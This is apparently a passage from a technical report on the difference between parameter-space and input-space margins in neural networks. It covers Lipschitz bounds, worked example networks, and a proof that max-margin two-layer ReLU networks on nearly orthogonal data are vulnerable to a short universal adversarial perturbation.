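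$$\gamma_{\text{in}} \;\ge\; L^{L/2}\, \gamma_{\text{par}},$$

with equality when the weights are as small as the predictor allows.

For $L = 2$ the factor is 2. Let $\beta = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and let the only training example be $x = (2, 1)$ with label $+1$. The output is 10 and the input margin is $10/5 = 2$. A network with one hidden neuron can represent $\beta$ with incoming weights $(3, 4)/\sqrt5$ and outgoing weight $\sqrt5$. Its squared weight norm is $5 + 5 = 10$, so its parameter margin is $10/10 = 1$, half the input margin. If the incoming weights are $(3, 4)$ and the outgoing weight is 1, the network computes the same function and has the same input margin, but its squared weight norm is $25 + 1 = 26$ and its parameter margin is $10/26 \approx 0.38$.

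The factor grows quickly with depth, from 5.2 for three layers to 16 for four and 100,000 for ten. A ten-layer linear network with a parameter margin of 0.00001 can therefore be as robust as a one-layer network with a parameter margin of 1. Comparing parameter margins across depths is meaningless without correcting for this factor.

Gradient flow reaches the equality in the limit. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro prove that its limiting direction has layers of equal norm, each aligned with the next, and that $\beta$ then has the largest possible L2 input margin. As Vardi notes in the survey, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers, so an initial imbalance shrinks only relative to the weights as they grow. Part of the rise in a linear network's parameter margin can come from this rebalancing, which doesn't change the decision boundary.

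### The architecture decides which norm

Gunasekar and colleagues compute the least weight norm for two other linear architectures that can represent every linear predictor. In a diagonal network, each hidden unit is connected to only one unit in the layer before it. With two layers, $\beta_k = u_k v_k$, where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the two weights on input $k$'s path. Since $u_k^2 + v_k^2 \ge 2 |u_k v_k|$, the least squared weight norm is $2 \|\beta\|_1$. The dual of the L1 norm is the L-infinity norm, so the parameter margin of the network with the least weight norm is half its L-infinity input margin.

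In their convolutional network, every layer but the last slides a filter over its input. The filter is as long as the input and wraps around at the ends. The Fourier transform, which describes a signal by the strength and phase of its frequencies, turns this sliding operation into multiplication frequency by frequency. The network therefore acts as a diagonal network on frequencies, and its least squared weight norm is

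$$L\, \|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}^{2/L}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \|z\|_p = \Big( \sum_k |z_k|^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

and $\hat\beta$ holds the Fourier coefficients of $\beta$. For $p \le 1$, statisticians call $\|z\|_p$ a bridge penalty. Minimizing it favours predictors that use few frequencies, and the preference strengthens with depth.

With two layers, $p = 1$ and the penalty is the L1 norm of the Fourier coefficients. Faghri and colleagues combine this with the dual-norm result. The dual norm is the magnitude of a perturbation's largest Fourier coefficient, so a two-layer linear convolutional network trained by gradient descent converges to the classifier that best resists perturbations when the magnitude of every Fourier coefficient is under the same limit.

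A two-pixel input is enough to show how the architectures differ. Its Fourier coefficients are the sum and the difference of the two pixels, each divided by $\sqrt2$. Suppose the training set is $(2, 1)$ with label $+1$ and $(-2, -1)$ with label $-1$. For each two-layer architecture, the table gives the predictor with the largest parameter margin and that predictor's input margin in three norms.

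| Two-layer linear network | Direction of $\beta$ | Parameter margin | L2 input margin | L-infinity input margin | Input margin with a limit on each frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | (2, 1) | 1.12 | **2.24** | 1.67 | 1.77 |
| Diagonal | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | **2.00** | 1.41 |
| Convolutional | (1, 1) | 1.06 | 2.12 | 1.50 | **2.12** |

The bold entries are the largest in their columns, and each is twice the parameter margin in its row. The diagonal network does not use the second pixel, which makes it the most robust to L-infinity attacks and the least robust to L2 attacks. All three networks can represent any of the three predictors. They differ only in which predictor requires the smallest weights.

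These results describe optima of the max-margin problem, which training does not always reach. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro show that the KKT point that gradient flow reaches in a diagonal network may not even be a local optimum. For two-layer convolutional networks, Gunasekar and colleagues prove convergence to the optimum for almost all separable datasets, but they assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. With three or more layers, the bridge penalty is no longer a norm, and they prove convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum.

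Depth also weakens the link to robustness. For $p < 1$, $\|\hat\beta\|_p$ is at least as large as $\|\hat\beta\|_1$, so $L^{L/2}$ times the parameter margin is only a lower bound on the frequency-limited input margin. The bound is exact only if $\hat\beta$ has a single nonzero coefficient. Gunasekar and colleagues leave open the case of filters much shorter than the input, which practical convolutional networks use. They also point out that earlier results imply a bias towards a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) in a fully connected two-layer linear network with more than one output, whereas a single layer would minimize the ordinary Euclidean norm.

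Faghri and colleagues tested the Fourier result on synthetic data, where the two-layer convolutional network slowly approached the best possible robustness. They also used the frequency limit to attack CIFAR-10 image classifiers, including some of the most robust models on a public leaderboard. Accuracy fell almost to zero at a limit of 20/255 per frequency, although the changes to the images still looked small. The theorem does not cover those models because they are deep and nonlinear, and Faghri and colleagues acknowledge gaps in extending their results beyond linear models.

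### Infinitely wide two-layer networks

In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) describe which functions a nonlinear two-layer network with infinitely many neurons can represent with small weights. Because such networks are homogeneous of order 2, each neuron contributes a function fixed by the direction of its weight vector, multiplied by the squared length of that vector.

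The *variation norm* of a function $f$ is the smallest total of these squared lengths among all the collections of neurons that represent $f$. It takes the place of $\|\beta\|$ in the linear case. The largest parameter margin that a network of any width can reach is

$$\gamma_1 = \max_{\|f\|_{\text{var}} \le 1}\; \min_i\, y_i f(x_i).$$

Chizat and Bach prove that gradient flow attains this maximum if the initial neurons cover every direction and the relevant quantities converge during training. This is stronger than convergence to a KKT point, but whether those quantities converge is an open question. The proof also requires the output to be differentiable in the weights, which holds for squared ReLU units. For ordinary ReLUs, they prove a partial result under an assumption they consider too strong. They give no rate of convergence in either case.

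Together, the parameter margin and the variation norm give only a lower bound on a point's distance from the boundary. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so one norm of $\beta$ determines how far each point is from the boundary. The variation norm limits how steep the function can be, which guarantees some distance, but it also counts neurons that have no effect between a data point and the nearest boundary. Adding a neuron that is active only in a remote region can raise the norm without changing any training example's input margin, so the actual distance may be much larger than the bound.

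Even with the architecture fixed, which margin is maximized depends on which weights are trained. If gradient descent trains only the output layer and keeps the random hidden weights fixed, it solves a kernel support vector machine, a max-margin problem with a different norm on functions. Chizat and Bach compared the two with 1,000 hidden neurons and two-dimensional data. Training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave smooth curves. In another run, where they trained both layers from very large initial weights, the network first approached the max-margin classifier of a kernel determined by those weights, and only later the variation-norm one. Saying that training "maximizes the margin" could therefore refer to either classifier, depending on when training stopped.

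### One word for several quantities

Papers use "margin" without qualification for quantities in different spaces. Chizat and Bach define a predictor's margin as its smallest output margin on the training set, which they describe as its "worst confidence". Lyu and Li also use the word for the output margin, but when they explain why their theorem needs separable data, they refer to a "margin between the data and decision boundary", which is a distance. This imprecision doesn't affect their explanation, because an example has a positive output margin exactly when it is on the correct side of the boundary. Faghri and colleagues define the margin as a distance, which is correct because their classifiers are linear.

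The ambiguity matters more when someone applies a theorem about one space to the other. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method to flag adversarial inputs to an existing classifier. Under the heading "Margin and Adversarial Robustness", it lists Lyu and Li's theorem next to guarantees that divide an output margin by a Lipschitz constant, without mentioning there that the theorem concerns the weights. The paper later makes the distinction and calls its own setting the "input-space counterpart of their parameter-space result".

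That counterpart needs more care than they give it. One step of their method changes an input by gradient ascent to increase its output margin, and they state that this ascent converges to a KKT point of a max-margin problem over inputs if the network is homogeneous in its parameters. But the ascent changes the input, so the analogy requires homogeneity in the input, which first-layer biases remove. The algorithm also keeps pixel values within a fixed range, so the input cannot grow without limit as the weights do in Lyu and Li's theorem. The detection guarantee depends on the Lipschitz constant and holds without this step.

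### Intuition from support vector machines

In a linear classifier, $w$ is both the list of weights and the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so its norm measures both the size of the weights and the steepness of the function. When researchers extended the theory to homogeneous networks, they replaced $\|w\|$ with $\|\theta\|^L$, which measures only the size of the weights, but kept the name "margin". Vardi explains the move to parameter space by noting that margin maximization for nonlinear predictors is "generally not well-defined". Researchers mainly wanted to explain why trained networks do well on new data, and the bounds used for this compare outputs with the size of the weights, which does not require a distance in input space.

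The margin is still sometimes described as a distance to the decision boundary, even though its definition has changed. Smorodinsky and colleagues (2026) introduce Lyu and Li's result by saying that "this geometric margin dictates the distance to the decision boundary", and give this as the reason many researchers expect margin maximization to help against attacks. They later write that convergence to a KKT point "inherently corresponds to pushing the network's decision boundary farther away" from the training data. Taken alone, both statements are wrong for ReLU networks in general. But they also write that the connection "is not absolute", cite work in which KKT points have poor robustness, and give the input margin a separate name, the "robustness margin". Their own result for the two-neuron network does not depend on the loose wording.

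Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir wrote in 2022 that "geometric intuition on linear predictors" leads people to expect more robustness from a larger margin. They warned that in more complex models, robustness and margin maximization in parameter space "do not align, and can even contradict each other". They supported this with a proof for two-layer ReLU networks on nearly orthogonal data.

### An inequality that runs one way

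The two margins are also easy to confuse because they are related. Lyu and Li's abstract includes the phrase "margin is closely related to robustness", which readers could take to mean that one measures the other. In the introduction, they state the exact relation for a ReLU network, where a training example's normalized margin divided by a Lipschitz constant is a lower bound on the example's L2 distance to the decision boundary. From this they conclude only that longer training "may have potential benefits" for robustness.

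Their caution is justified, because a lower bound on the distance can rise without the distance rising. In the two-neuron example of the first section, moving from the bias-free network to the lopsided one raises the parameter margin but lowers the input margin.

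## How much input distance does a parameter margin guarantee?

A network with small weights can't change its output quickly as its input changes, so a parameter margin guarantees some distance to the decision boundary. For a fully connected ReLU network, the guaranteed L2 distance is the parameter margin times a factor that depends only on the depth. The actual distance can be hundreds of thousands of times larger than the guaranteed one, and a network with a smaller parameter margin than another can have a larger actual distance.

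Researchers rely on such guarantees because exact distances are hard to compute. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) notes that finding a network's input margin is NP-complete and that even approximating it is hard.

### From outputs to distances

An output margin alone does not guarantee any particular input distance. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) move a CIFAR-10 image towards the decision boundary of a ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier. The output margin falls from 10.2 to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. Converting a margin into a distance also requires a limit on how fast the output can change with the input.

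Divide all the weights by their norm to get $\hat\theta = \theta/\|\theta\|$. This normalized network has the same decision boundary, and its smallest output margin on the training set is exactly $\gamma_{\text{par}}$. Let $\beta$ be its Lipschitz constant in the chosen input norm. If a perturbation $\delta$ takes a correctly classified training example to the boundary, the normalized output changes by at least $\gamma_{\text{par}}$, but it can change by at most $\beta\|\delta\|$. Therefore

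$$\gamma_{\text{in}} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma_{\text{par}}}{\beta}.$$

Lyu and Li give this argument for any input norm. It explains why the lopsided network in the first section is less robust than the bias-free one. The lopsided network has a larger $\gamma_{\text{par}}$ (0.82 versus 0.71), but its $\beta$ is larger by a greater factor (1.22 versus 0.71), so its guaranteed distance is 0.67 instead of 1. The guarantee is exact for both networks.

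### Bounding the Lipschitz constant by the weights

In a fully connected ReLU network without biases, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_l$, and all but the last then apply ReLUs. A ReLU never increases the distance between two signals. The matrix increases it by at most a factor of $\|W_l\|_2$, its spectral norm, which is the most that the matrix can lengthen a vector of length 1. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm $\|W_l\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the normalized network, whose squared entries add up to 1, this gives

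$$\beta \;\le\; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|\hat W_l\|_2 \;\le\; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|\hat W_l\|_F \;\le\; \Big( \frac1L \sum_{l=1}^{L} \|\hat W_l\|_F^2 \Big)^{L/2} = L^{-L/2}.$$

The last inequality compares a geometric mean with an arithmetic mean. The result is

$$\gamma_{\text{in}} \;\ge\; L^{L/2}\, \gamma_{\text{par}},$$

so the L2 input margin of a two-layer network is at least twice its parameter margin. Fully connected linear networks obey the same inequality, and training makes it exact for them.

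The bounds that use products of layer norms come from *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016), which aimed to explain why trained networks do well on new data.

The last step adds no slack when all the layers have the same Frobenius norm. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the fact that networks fitting their data with the smallest possible weights have this property. For these networks, any slack comes from the earlier steps.

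First-layer biases do not affect the bound, because they cancel when one compares the first layer's weighted inputs at two points and so do not appear in the product of matrix norms. They do count towards $\|\theta\|$, which leaves the matrices a smaller share of the normalized weights.

Convolutional layers weaken the guarantee because they reuse the same weights at many positions. A layer with 3-by-3 filters adds up nine shifted copies of its input, each multiplied by its own block of weights. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the layer can multiply the norm of its input by up to three times the norm of its filter weights. Each such layer can therefore reduce the guaranteed distance by a factor of 3.

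With more than two classes, an attacker can lower the correct class's score and raise another's at the same time. For L2 perturbations, Brau and colleagues account for this by dividing the difference between the two highest scores by $\sqrt2$ times the Lipschitz constant. Sokolić and colleagues multiply by $\sqrt2$ instead of dividing by it, which makes their bound twice too large. If the input is a single number $x$ and the two class scores are $x$ and $-x$, their formula guarantees a distance of 2 at $x = 1$, but the boundary is at 0, only 1 away. A network with a single output doesn't need the $\sqrt2$ factor.

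### Converting to other input norms

For any perturbation of $d$ numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt d\, \|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The L-infinity input margin is therefore between $1/\sqrt d$ times the L2 input margin and the full L2 input margin. The parameter margin of a fully connected ReLU network guarantees an L-infinity distance of only $L^{L/2}\gamma_{\text{par}}/\sqrt d$. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 55. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) calculates that ruling out L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, a common attack size, in this way requires an L2 guarantee of 1.739.

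The loss is real when the shortest L2 attack spreads evenly over all the input values. If the output depends on only one input value, the L2 and L-infinity distances are equal, and the conversion makes the guarantee smaller than necessary by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Measuring $\beta$ in the L-infinity norm from the start, as the largest L1 norm of the gradient, avoids this. An L2 guarantee holds for L1 attacks with the same radius because a vector's L1 norm is never smaller than its L2 norm.

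### What a lower bound leaves open

The inequality sets a minimum distance between the boundary and the training data, but no maximum. Suppose two two-layer networks fit the same data with parameter margins of 0.3 and 0.1. The first network's boundary must be at least 0.6 away from every training example, and the second's at least 0.2. The actual distance to the nearest example could still be 0.6 for the first network and 50 for the second. A larger parameter margin raises the minimum, but the network with the largest input margin may have a very low minimum.

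There is also no constant C for which the input margin is always at most C times the parameter margin. As in linear networks, unbalanced layers can make the parameter margin arbitrarily small without moving the boundary. Even networks with balanced weights can have a tiny parameter margin and a large input margin.

The upper limit on the input margin comes from the data. A straight line between two examples with opposite labels has to cross the boundary, so at least one of them is no farther from the boundary than half the distance between them.

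### Three networks for one dataset

Vardi and colleagues use a small dataset to build intuition for their general theorem about nearly orthogonal data. Each of the $d$ training inputs is $x_i = \sqrt d\, e_i$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Half the inputs are labeled $+1$ and half $-1$. They compare two networks that use one neuron per example, one with biases and one without. This section adds a third network with two neurons. All figures below were computed for this report from the definitions, with $d = 10{,}000$.

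Each input is 100 in one position and 0 in the other 9,999. Any two examples are 141.4 apart, so no classifier can have an input margin above 70.7. All three networks have two layers and output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on every training example, so each network's parameter margin is $1/\|\theta\|^2$.

To compare them fairly, give each network the smallest weights that compute its function. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $c$ does not change the output. The neuron's contribution to the squared norm is smallest when the two parts are equal, and it is then $2|v_j|\,\|(w_j, b_j)\|$. The squared weight norm is therefore

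$$\|\theta\|^2 = 2 \sum_j |v_j|\, \|(w_j, b_j)\|.$$

**The averaging network** has one neuron for each class. The positive neuron has weight 0.01 on each of the 5,000 positions that belong to positive examples, and the negative neuron has the same weight on the other 5,000. The output is the positive neuron's value minus the negative neuron's. On a positive example, the positive neuron gives $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ and the negative neuron gives 0. Each weight vector has length $0.01 \times \sqrt{5000} = 0.707$, so the squared weight norm is $2 \times (0.707 + 0.707) = 2.83$ and the parameter margin is $1/2.83 = 0.354$.

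When both neurons are active, the gradient of the output has 10,000 entries, each $\pm 0.01$, so its length is 1. The output is no steeper anywhere else, so a perturbation shorter than 1 cannot bring it from 1 to 0. Subtracting 0.01 from every positive position and adding 0.01 to every negative one is a perturbation of length 1, and it brings the output to 0 because both neurons then give 0.5. The L2 input margin is therefore 1.

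**The pointwise network** has one neuron per example and no biases. Neuron $j$ has weight 0.01 on position $j$ and an outgoing weight equal to the label $y_j$. On example $i$, neuron $i$ outputs 1 and every other neuron outputs 0. The squared weight norm is $2 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 200$, and the parameter margin is 0.005.

Each training example leaves the 9,999 other neurons at their kinks, so any increase in a position activates its neuron. Adding 0.02 to each of the 5,000 negative positions of a positive example makes their neurons contribute $-5000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = -1$, which lowers the output to 0. This perturbation has length $0.02 \times \sqrt{5000} = 1.41$. Vardi and colleagues use one twice as long, which lowers the output to $-1$. Also lowering the example's own position shortens the attack by only about 0.0001. Lowering the other positive positions does nothing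 because their neurons are already off. In the averaging network, lowering those positions does help the attacker, which is why that network's boundary is closer.

**The isolating network** also has one neuron per example, but with weight 0.02 and bias $-1$. On example $i$, neuron $i$ gives $0.02 \times 100 - 1 = 1$. Every other neuron receives $-1$ and stays off until its own position exceeds 50. A perturbation shorter than 50 therefore cannot switch neuron $i$ off or another neuron on. Lowering the example's own position by 50 brings the output to 0, so the input margin is 50. Reversing the output's sign takes a perturbation of length 70.7. Each neuron's incoming weights and bias have norm $\sqrt{0.02^2 + 1^2} = 1.0002$, so the squared weight norm is $2 \times 10{,}000 \times 1.0002 = 20{,}004$ and the parameter margin is 0.00005.

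| Network | Squared weight norm | Parameter margin | Guaranteed L2 distance | L2 input margin | L-infinity input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2.83 | 0.354 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Pointwise | 200 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| Isolating | 20,004 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 50 | 50 |

The guarantee holds in every row, but the two margins rank the networks in opposite orders. The averaging network has about 7,000 times the parameter margin of the isolating network but only one fiftieth of its L2 input margin. In L-infinity, the averaging network's input margin is smaller by a factor of 5,000, because the attack on it spreads evenly over all the positions.

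No bias-free two-layer network of any width has a larger parameter margin on this dataset than the averaging network. With biases, the maximum is 0.408. One network that reaches this maximum has two neurons, each with a bias of 0.25, a weight of 0.0075 on its own class's positions and a weight of $-0.0025$ on the other's. Its L2 input margin is still 1. The parameter margin of a two-layer network therefore cannot guarantee an input distance above 0.82 on these data, although input margins of up to 70.7 are possible.

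### What a bias buys and what it costs

A negative bias makes a neuron ignore small signals, which protects it from perturbations in positions that belong to other examples. The cost comes from counting the bias in the weight norm. If a neuron's kink is at distance $t$ from the origin, then $|b| = t\,\|w\|$ and

$$\|(w, b)\| = \|w\| \sqrt{1 + t^2}.$$

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove that the same factor appears in the weight norm needed to represent a whole function of a single number. For a two-layer ReLU network with a free linear term, the minimum of half the squared weight norm is the sum of the function's changes in slope, each multiplied by $\sqrt{1 + x^2}$ at its location $x$. The factor disappears if the norm leaves out the biases. They argue for including the biases because gradient-based training treats them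 like other weights.

In the isolating network the kinks are at distance 50, so this factor is about 50. The weights also have to be twice as large as in the pointwise network, because each neuron must rise from 0 to 1 over half the distance. Together, these make each neuron's contribution to the parameter norm about 100 times as large.

A much smaller bias already buys a lot of robustness. Put every neuron's kink at distance $t$ from the origin, with $t$ between 0 and 50, and set its weight to $1/(100 - t)$ so that it still gives 1 on its own example. An attacker who switches on $m$ wrong neurons has to raise each of their positions by $t$ before anything happens. The shortest such attack changes the $m$ positions and the example's own position by equal amounts, and its length is

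$$\frac{100 + (m - 1)\,t}{\sqrt{m + 1}}.$$

The input margin is the smallest of these values over all $m$ from 0 to 5,000.

| Kink distance $t$ | Weight | Bias | Parameter margin | L2 input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pointwise) | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.0101 | −0.0101 | 0.0035 | 19.8 |
| 25 | 0.0133 | −0.333 | 0.00015 | 70.7 |
| 50 (isolating) | 0.0200 | −1 | 0.00005 | 50 |

Moving the kinks from 0 to 1 lowers the parameter margin by 30 percent and makes the input margin 14 times larger. At $t = 25$ the input margin is the largest that any classifier could have on these data. Beyond about $t = 29$ it falls, because a smaller change to the input can then switch off the correct neuron. Both margins are smaller for the isolating network than for the one with $t = 25$, so the two margins do not always rank networks in opposite orders either.

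### Where the guarantee loses distance

For the isolating network, the guaranteed distance is 500,000 times smaller than the real one. The theorem of Sokolić and colleagues is a chain of progressively weaker bounds, which shows where the loss occurs. Each bound divides the output margin, here 1, by a larger estimate of the network's steepness than the one before. The last bound, in the table row above the actual input margin, also counts the biases and equals twice the parameter margin.

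| Estimate of steepness | Averaging | Pointwise | Isolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope between the example and the boundary distance | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Steepest slope anywhere | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Product of Frobenius norms, with biases | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| *Actual L2 input margin* | *1* | *1.41* | *50* |

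Within 50 of a training example, the isolating network has a slope of at most 0.02, and this bound gives the exact distance. The network reaches its maximum slope of 2 only where all 10,000 neurons are active, which requires every position of the input to exceed 50. Such an input is more than 5,000 from the origin, while the training examples are 100 from it. Using the maximum slope instead of the local one gives a guaranteed distance 100 times smaller than the exact distance.

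Going from spectral to Frobenius norms reduces the guaranteed distance by another factor of 100. The first-layer matrix multiplies every position by 0.02, so its spectral norm is 0.02, but its 10,000 nonzero entries give it a Frobenius norm of 2. Sokolić and colleagues point out that the Frobenius norm does not depend on the angles between a matrix's rows, so a bound that uses it must cover the worst case, in which all the rows point the same way. For $L$ square matrices of size $M$ with perpendicular rows of length 1, the product of spectral norms is 1 and the product of Frobenius norms is $M^{L/2}$. Counting the biases reduces the guaranteed distance for the isolating network by a final factor of 50.

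In deep networks, even the product of spectral norms can greatly overestimate the Lipschitz constant. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this product arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks, but warns that it can be overly conservative. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared layer-by-layer bounds like this one with the steepest slope they could find at actual inputs. For a small classifier of points in the plane, the bound was 389, while the steepest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 at a million points across the whole input region. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope they found. Their tests on combinations of the images where the slope was steepest suggest that the true Lipschitz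 constant near the data is close to that slope.

Even for a small network, the guarantee can be too weak to matter. After long training, Lyu and Li's MNIST network had a margin of about 0.0012, normalized by the product of its layer norms. If all its layers were fully connected, this margin would guarantee that no L2 perturbation smaller than about 0.0008 could change the classification of a training image, after dividing by $\sqrt2$ to account for multiple classes. A perturbation of that size changes a single pixel by about a fifth of one brightness step, out of 255. The network's convolutional layers weaken the guarantee further.

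*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the basic inequality gives the best possible guarantee if one knows only the network's Lipschitz constant and outputs. The guarantee can still be loose for a particular network, but this comes from the function the network computes rather than from its decision boundary. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that every decision boundary of a Lipschitz classifier also belongs to a function for which the Lipschitz guarantee is exact. With two classes, one such function is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope never exceeds 1, so the guaranteed distance equals the actual distance. The proof does not bound the weights that a ReLU network would need to compute this function, so the network's parameter margin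 could still be tiny.

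## Can a bias toward large parameter margin produce a non-robust network?

A bias toward large parameter margin can produce a non-robust network, and on some data it always does. Vardi and colleagues proved in 2022 that if the training inputs are nearly orthogonal (their inner products are small compared with their squared lengths), every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow can converge to is vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. A much more robust network fits the same data, but gradient flow does not converge to it because it is not a KKT point of the max-margin problem.

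The hand-built networks of the previous section show that one margin can be large while the other is small, but they do not show which network results from training. Several earlier proofs had a similar gap. They explained adversarial examples in networks with random weights, but, as Vardi and colleagues point out, trained weights are not random.

### A robust network exists

Suppose the training set has $m$ inputs in $d$ dimensions, each with length $\sqrt d$ and a label of $+1$ or $-1$. Let $p$ be the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. Inputs with random directions are nearly orthogonal when $d$ is large. For example, in 10,000 dimensions, each input has a squared length of 10,000, while the inner product of two random inputs is typically on the order of 100.

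Nearly orthogonal inputs are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so the data leave room for an input margin of order $\sqrt d$. Vardi and colleagues first show that a two-layer network can achieve this. Suppose that $p \le \kappa d$ for some constant $\kappa$ below 1. Their network has one neuron per example:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} y_j\, \sigma\!\left( \frac{2\, x_j \cdot x}{(1-\kappa)\, d} - \frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa} \right).$$

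Neuron $j$ has pre-activation exactly 1 on its own example and at most $-1$ on any other. Its weight vector has length $2/((1-\kappa)\sqrt d)$, so an input perturbation of length $(1-\kappa)\sqrt d/4$ changes the pre-activation by at most $1/2$. After such a perturbation, the example's own neuron still outputs at least $1/2$ and all the others stay off, so flipping the prediction takes a longer perturbation.

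For exactly orthogonal inputs, $\kappa = 0$ and this is the isolating network of the previous section. The construction also works for datasets with many more than $d$ inputs. If the number of random inputs is at most a fixed power of $d$, $p \le d/2$ with high probability for large $d$.

### Every KKT point has a short universal perturbation

The main theorem limits the size of the dataset:

$$m \;\le\; \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}.$$

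This allows about $d/3$ examples if the inputs are exactly orthogonal, and roughly $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic factor, if their directions are random. Let $c$ be the fraction of the training examples that belong to the smaller class, so $c = 1/2$ for balanced data. (The paper also uses the letter $c$ for the unrelated constant $\kappa$ above.)

Under these conditions, Vardi and colleagues prove that for every KKT point of the max-margin problem there is a vector

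$$z = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i, \qquad \|z\| = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2 m}}\right),$$

with $\eta > 0$, such that $f(\theta; x_i - z) \le -1$ for every positive example and $f(\theta; x_i + z) \ge 1$ for every negative one. The notation $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. To build the attack, one adds up the positive examples, subtracts the negative ones and scales the result. Subtracting $z$ flips every positive training example, and adding it flips every negative one.

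The perturbation is short compared with $\sqrt d$ only if $c^2 m$ is large, so the theorem gives no useful bound when there are only a few examples or almost none in one class. If the inner products stay bounded and $m$ grows in proportion to $d$, the length of $z$ stays bounded while the robust network's input margin grows like $\sqrt d$. With about $\sqrt d$ random inputs, the length of $z$ grows like $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

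The same $z$ works for all the training examples. Researchers had already seen such *universal* perturbations in practice, where one small change alters a network's predictions on many inputs. The vector also depends only on the training set, so it works against every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow might reach on those data. This matches another known effect, *transferability*, in which a perturbation that changes one network's predictions also changes those of others. An attacker who has the training data could compute $z$ without access to the network.

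### What the KKT conditions do to a neuron

The proof starts from the KKT conditions for a two-layer ReLU network, here with the weights and bias written separately:

$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad b_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}.$$

As before, $\lambda_i$ is the multiplier of example $i$, and $s_{ij}$ indicates whether the example activates neuron $j$. The bias is the sum of the coefficients in the formula for the weight vector.

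This rules out the isolating network. In that network, the neuron for a positive example is active on that example alone, so its weight vector has a single coefficient, which is positive. The KKT conditions would then give the neuron a positive bias, but it needs a bias of $-1$ to be inactive on the other examples.

The general proof tracks how much each example shapes the neurons. Call a neuron positive if its output weight is positive and negative if its output weight is negative, and define the influence of example $i$ on the positive neurons as

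$$A_i^+ = \sum_{j:\, v_j > 0} v_j^2\, \lambda_i\, s_{ij}.$$

$A_i^-$ is the corresponding quantity for the negative neurons. When an input $x$ activates all the positive neurons, they contribute $\sum_i y_i A_i^+ (x_i \cdot x + 1)$ to the output. At $x = x_j$, the influence of example $j$ is multiplied by $d + 1$, and the influence of any other example is multiplied by at most $p + 1$ in absolute value. Each example therefore affects the output at its own position far more than at the other examples.

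### The proof in three steps

**All the training examples attain output margin 1.** Suppose that one example has an output margin above 1. Its multiplier is then zero, so it has no influence on any neuron, and its output comes entirely from the other examples. If $A$ is the largest influence that any example has on either group of neurons, the others can supply at most $m(p+1)A$. It follows that

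$$A > \frac{1}{m(p+1)} \ge \frac{3}{d+1}.$$

Now take the example with influence $A$. It must belong to the same class as the neurons it influences most, because an example of the opposite class pushes down the inputs of those neurons and would switch them off. Its own influence raises its output margin by $(d+1)A$, and the other examples can lower it by at most $2m(p+1)A$. The factor 3 in the limit on $m$ ensures that this reduction is at most two thirds of $(d+1)A$, so the output margin is at least $(d+1)A/3$, which is greater than 1. Its multiplier is then also zero, which contradicts its having any influence.

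**The contribution of the positive neurons does not rise.** Take a positive example and move it in the direction $-u$, where $u = \sum_l y_l x_l$. For a positive neuron,

$$w_j \cdot u = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i s_{ij} \Big( d + \sum_{l \ne i} y_i y_l\, x_i \cdot x_l \Big) \;\ge\; v_j\, (d - mp) \sum_i \lambda_i s_{ij} \;\ge\; 0.$$

Every input in the weight vector has a component along $u$ whose sign matches its label. The limit on $m$ keeps the cross terms smaller than $d$, so these components cannot cancel. Moving against $u$ therefore never increases a positive neuron's pre-activation.

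**The negative neurons' contribution changes the output's sign.** By the same calculation, moving against $u$ increases the inputs to the negative neurons. The increase doesn't affect the output while a neuron stays below its kink, so the proof divides the move into two parts. The KKT conditions limit how far below its kink any neuron can be on a training example, and a move of $\eta_1 u$ with $\eta_1 = (p+1)/(d - mp)$ is enough to bring all the negative neurons to their kinks or beyond.

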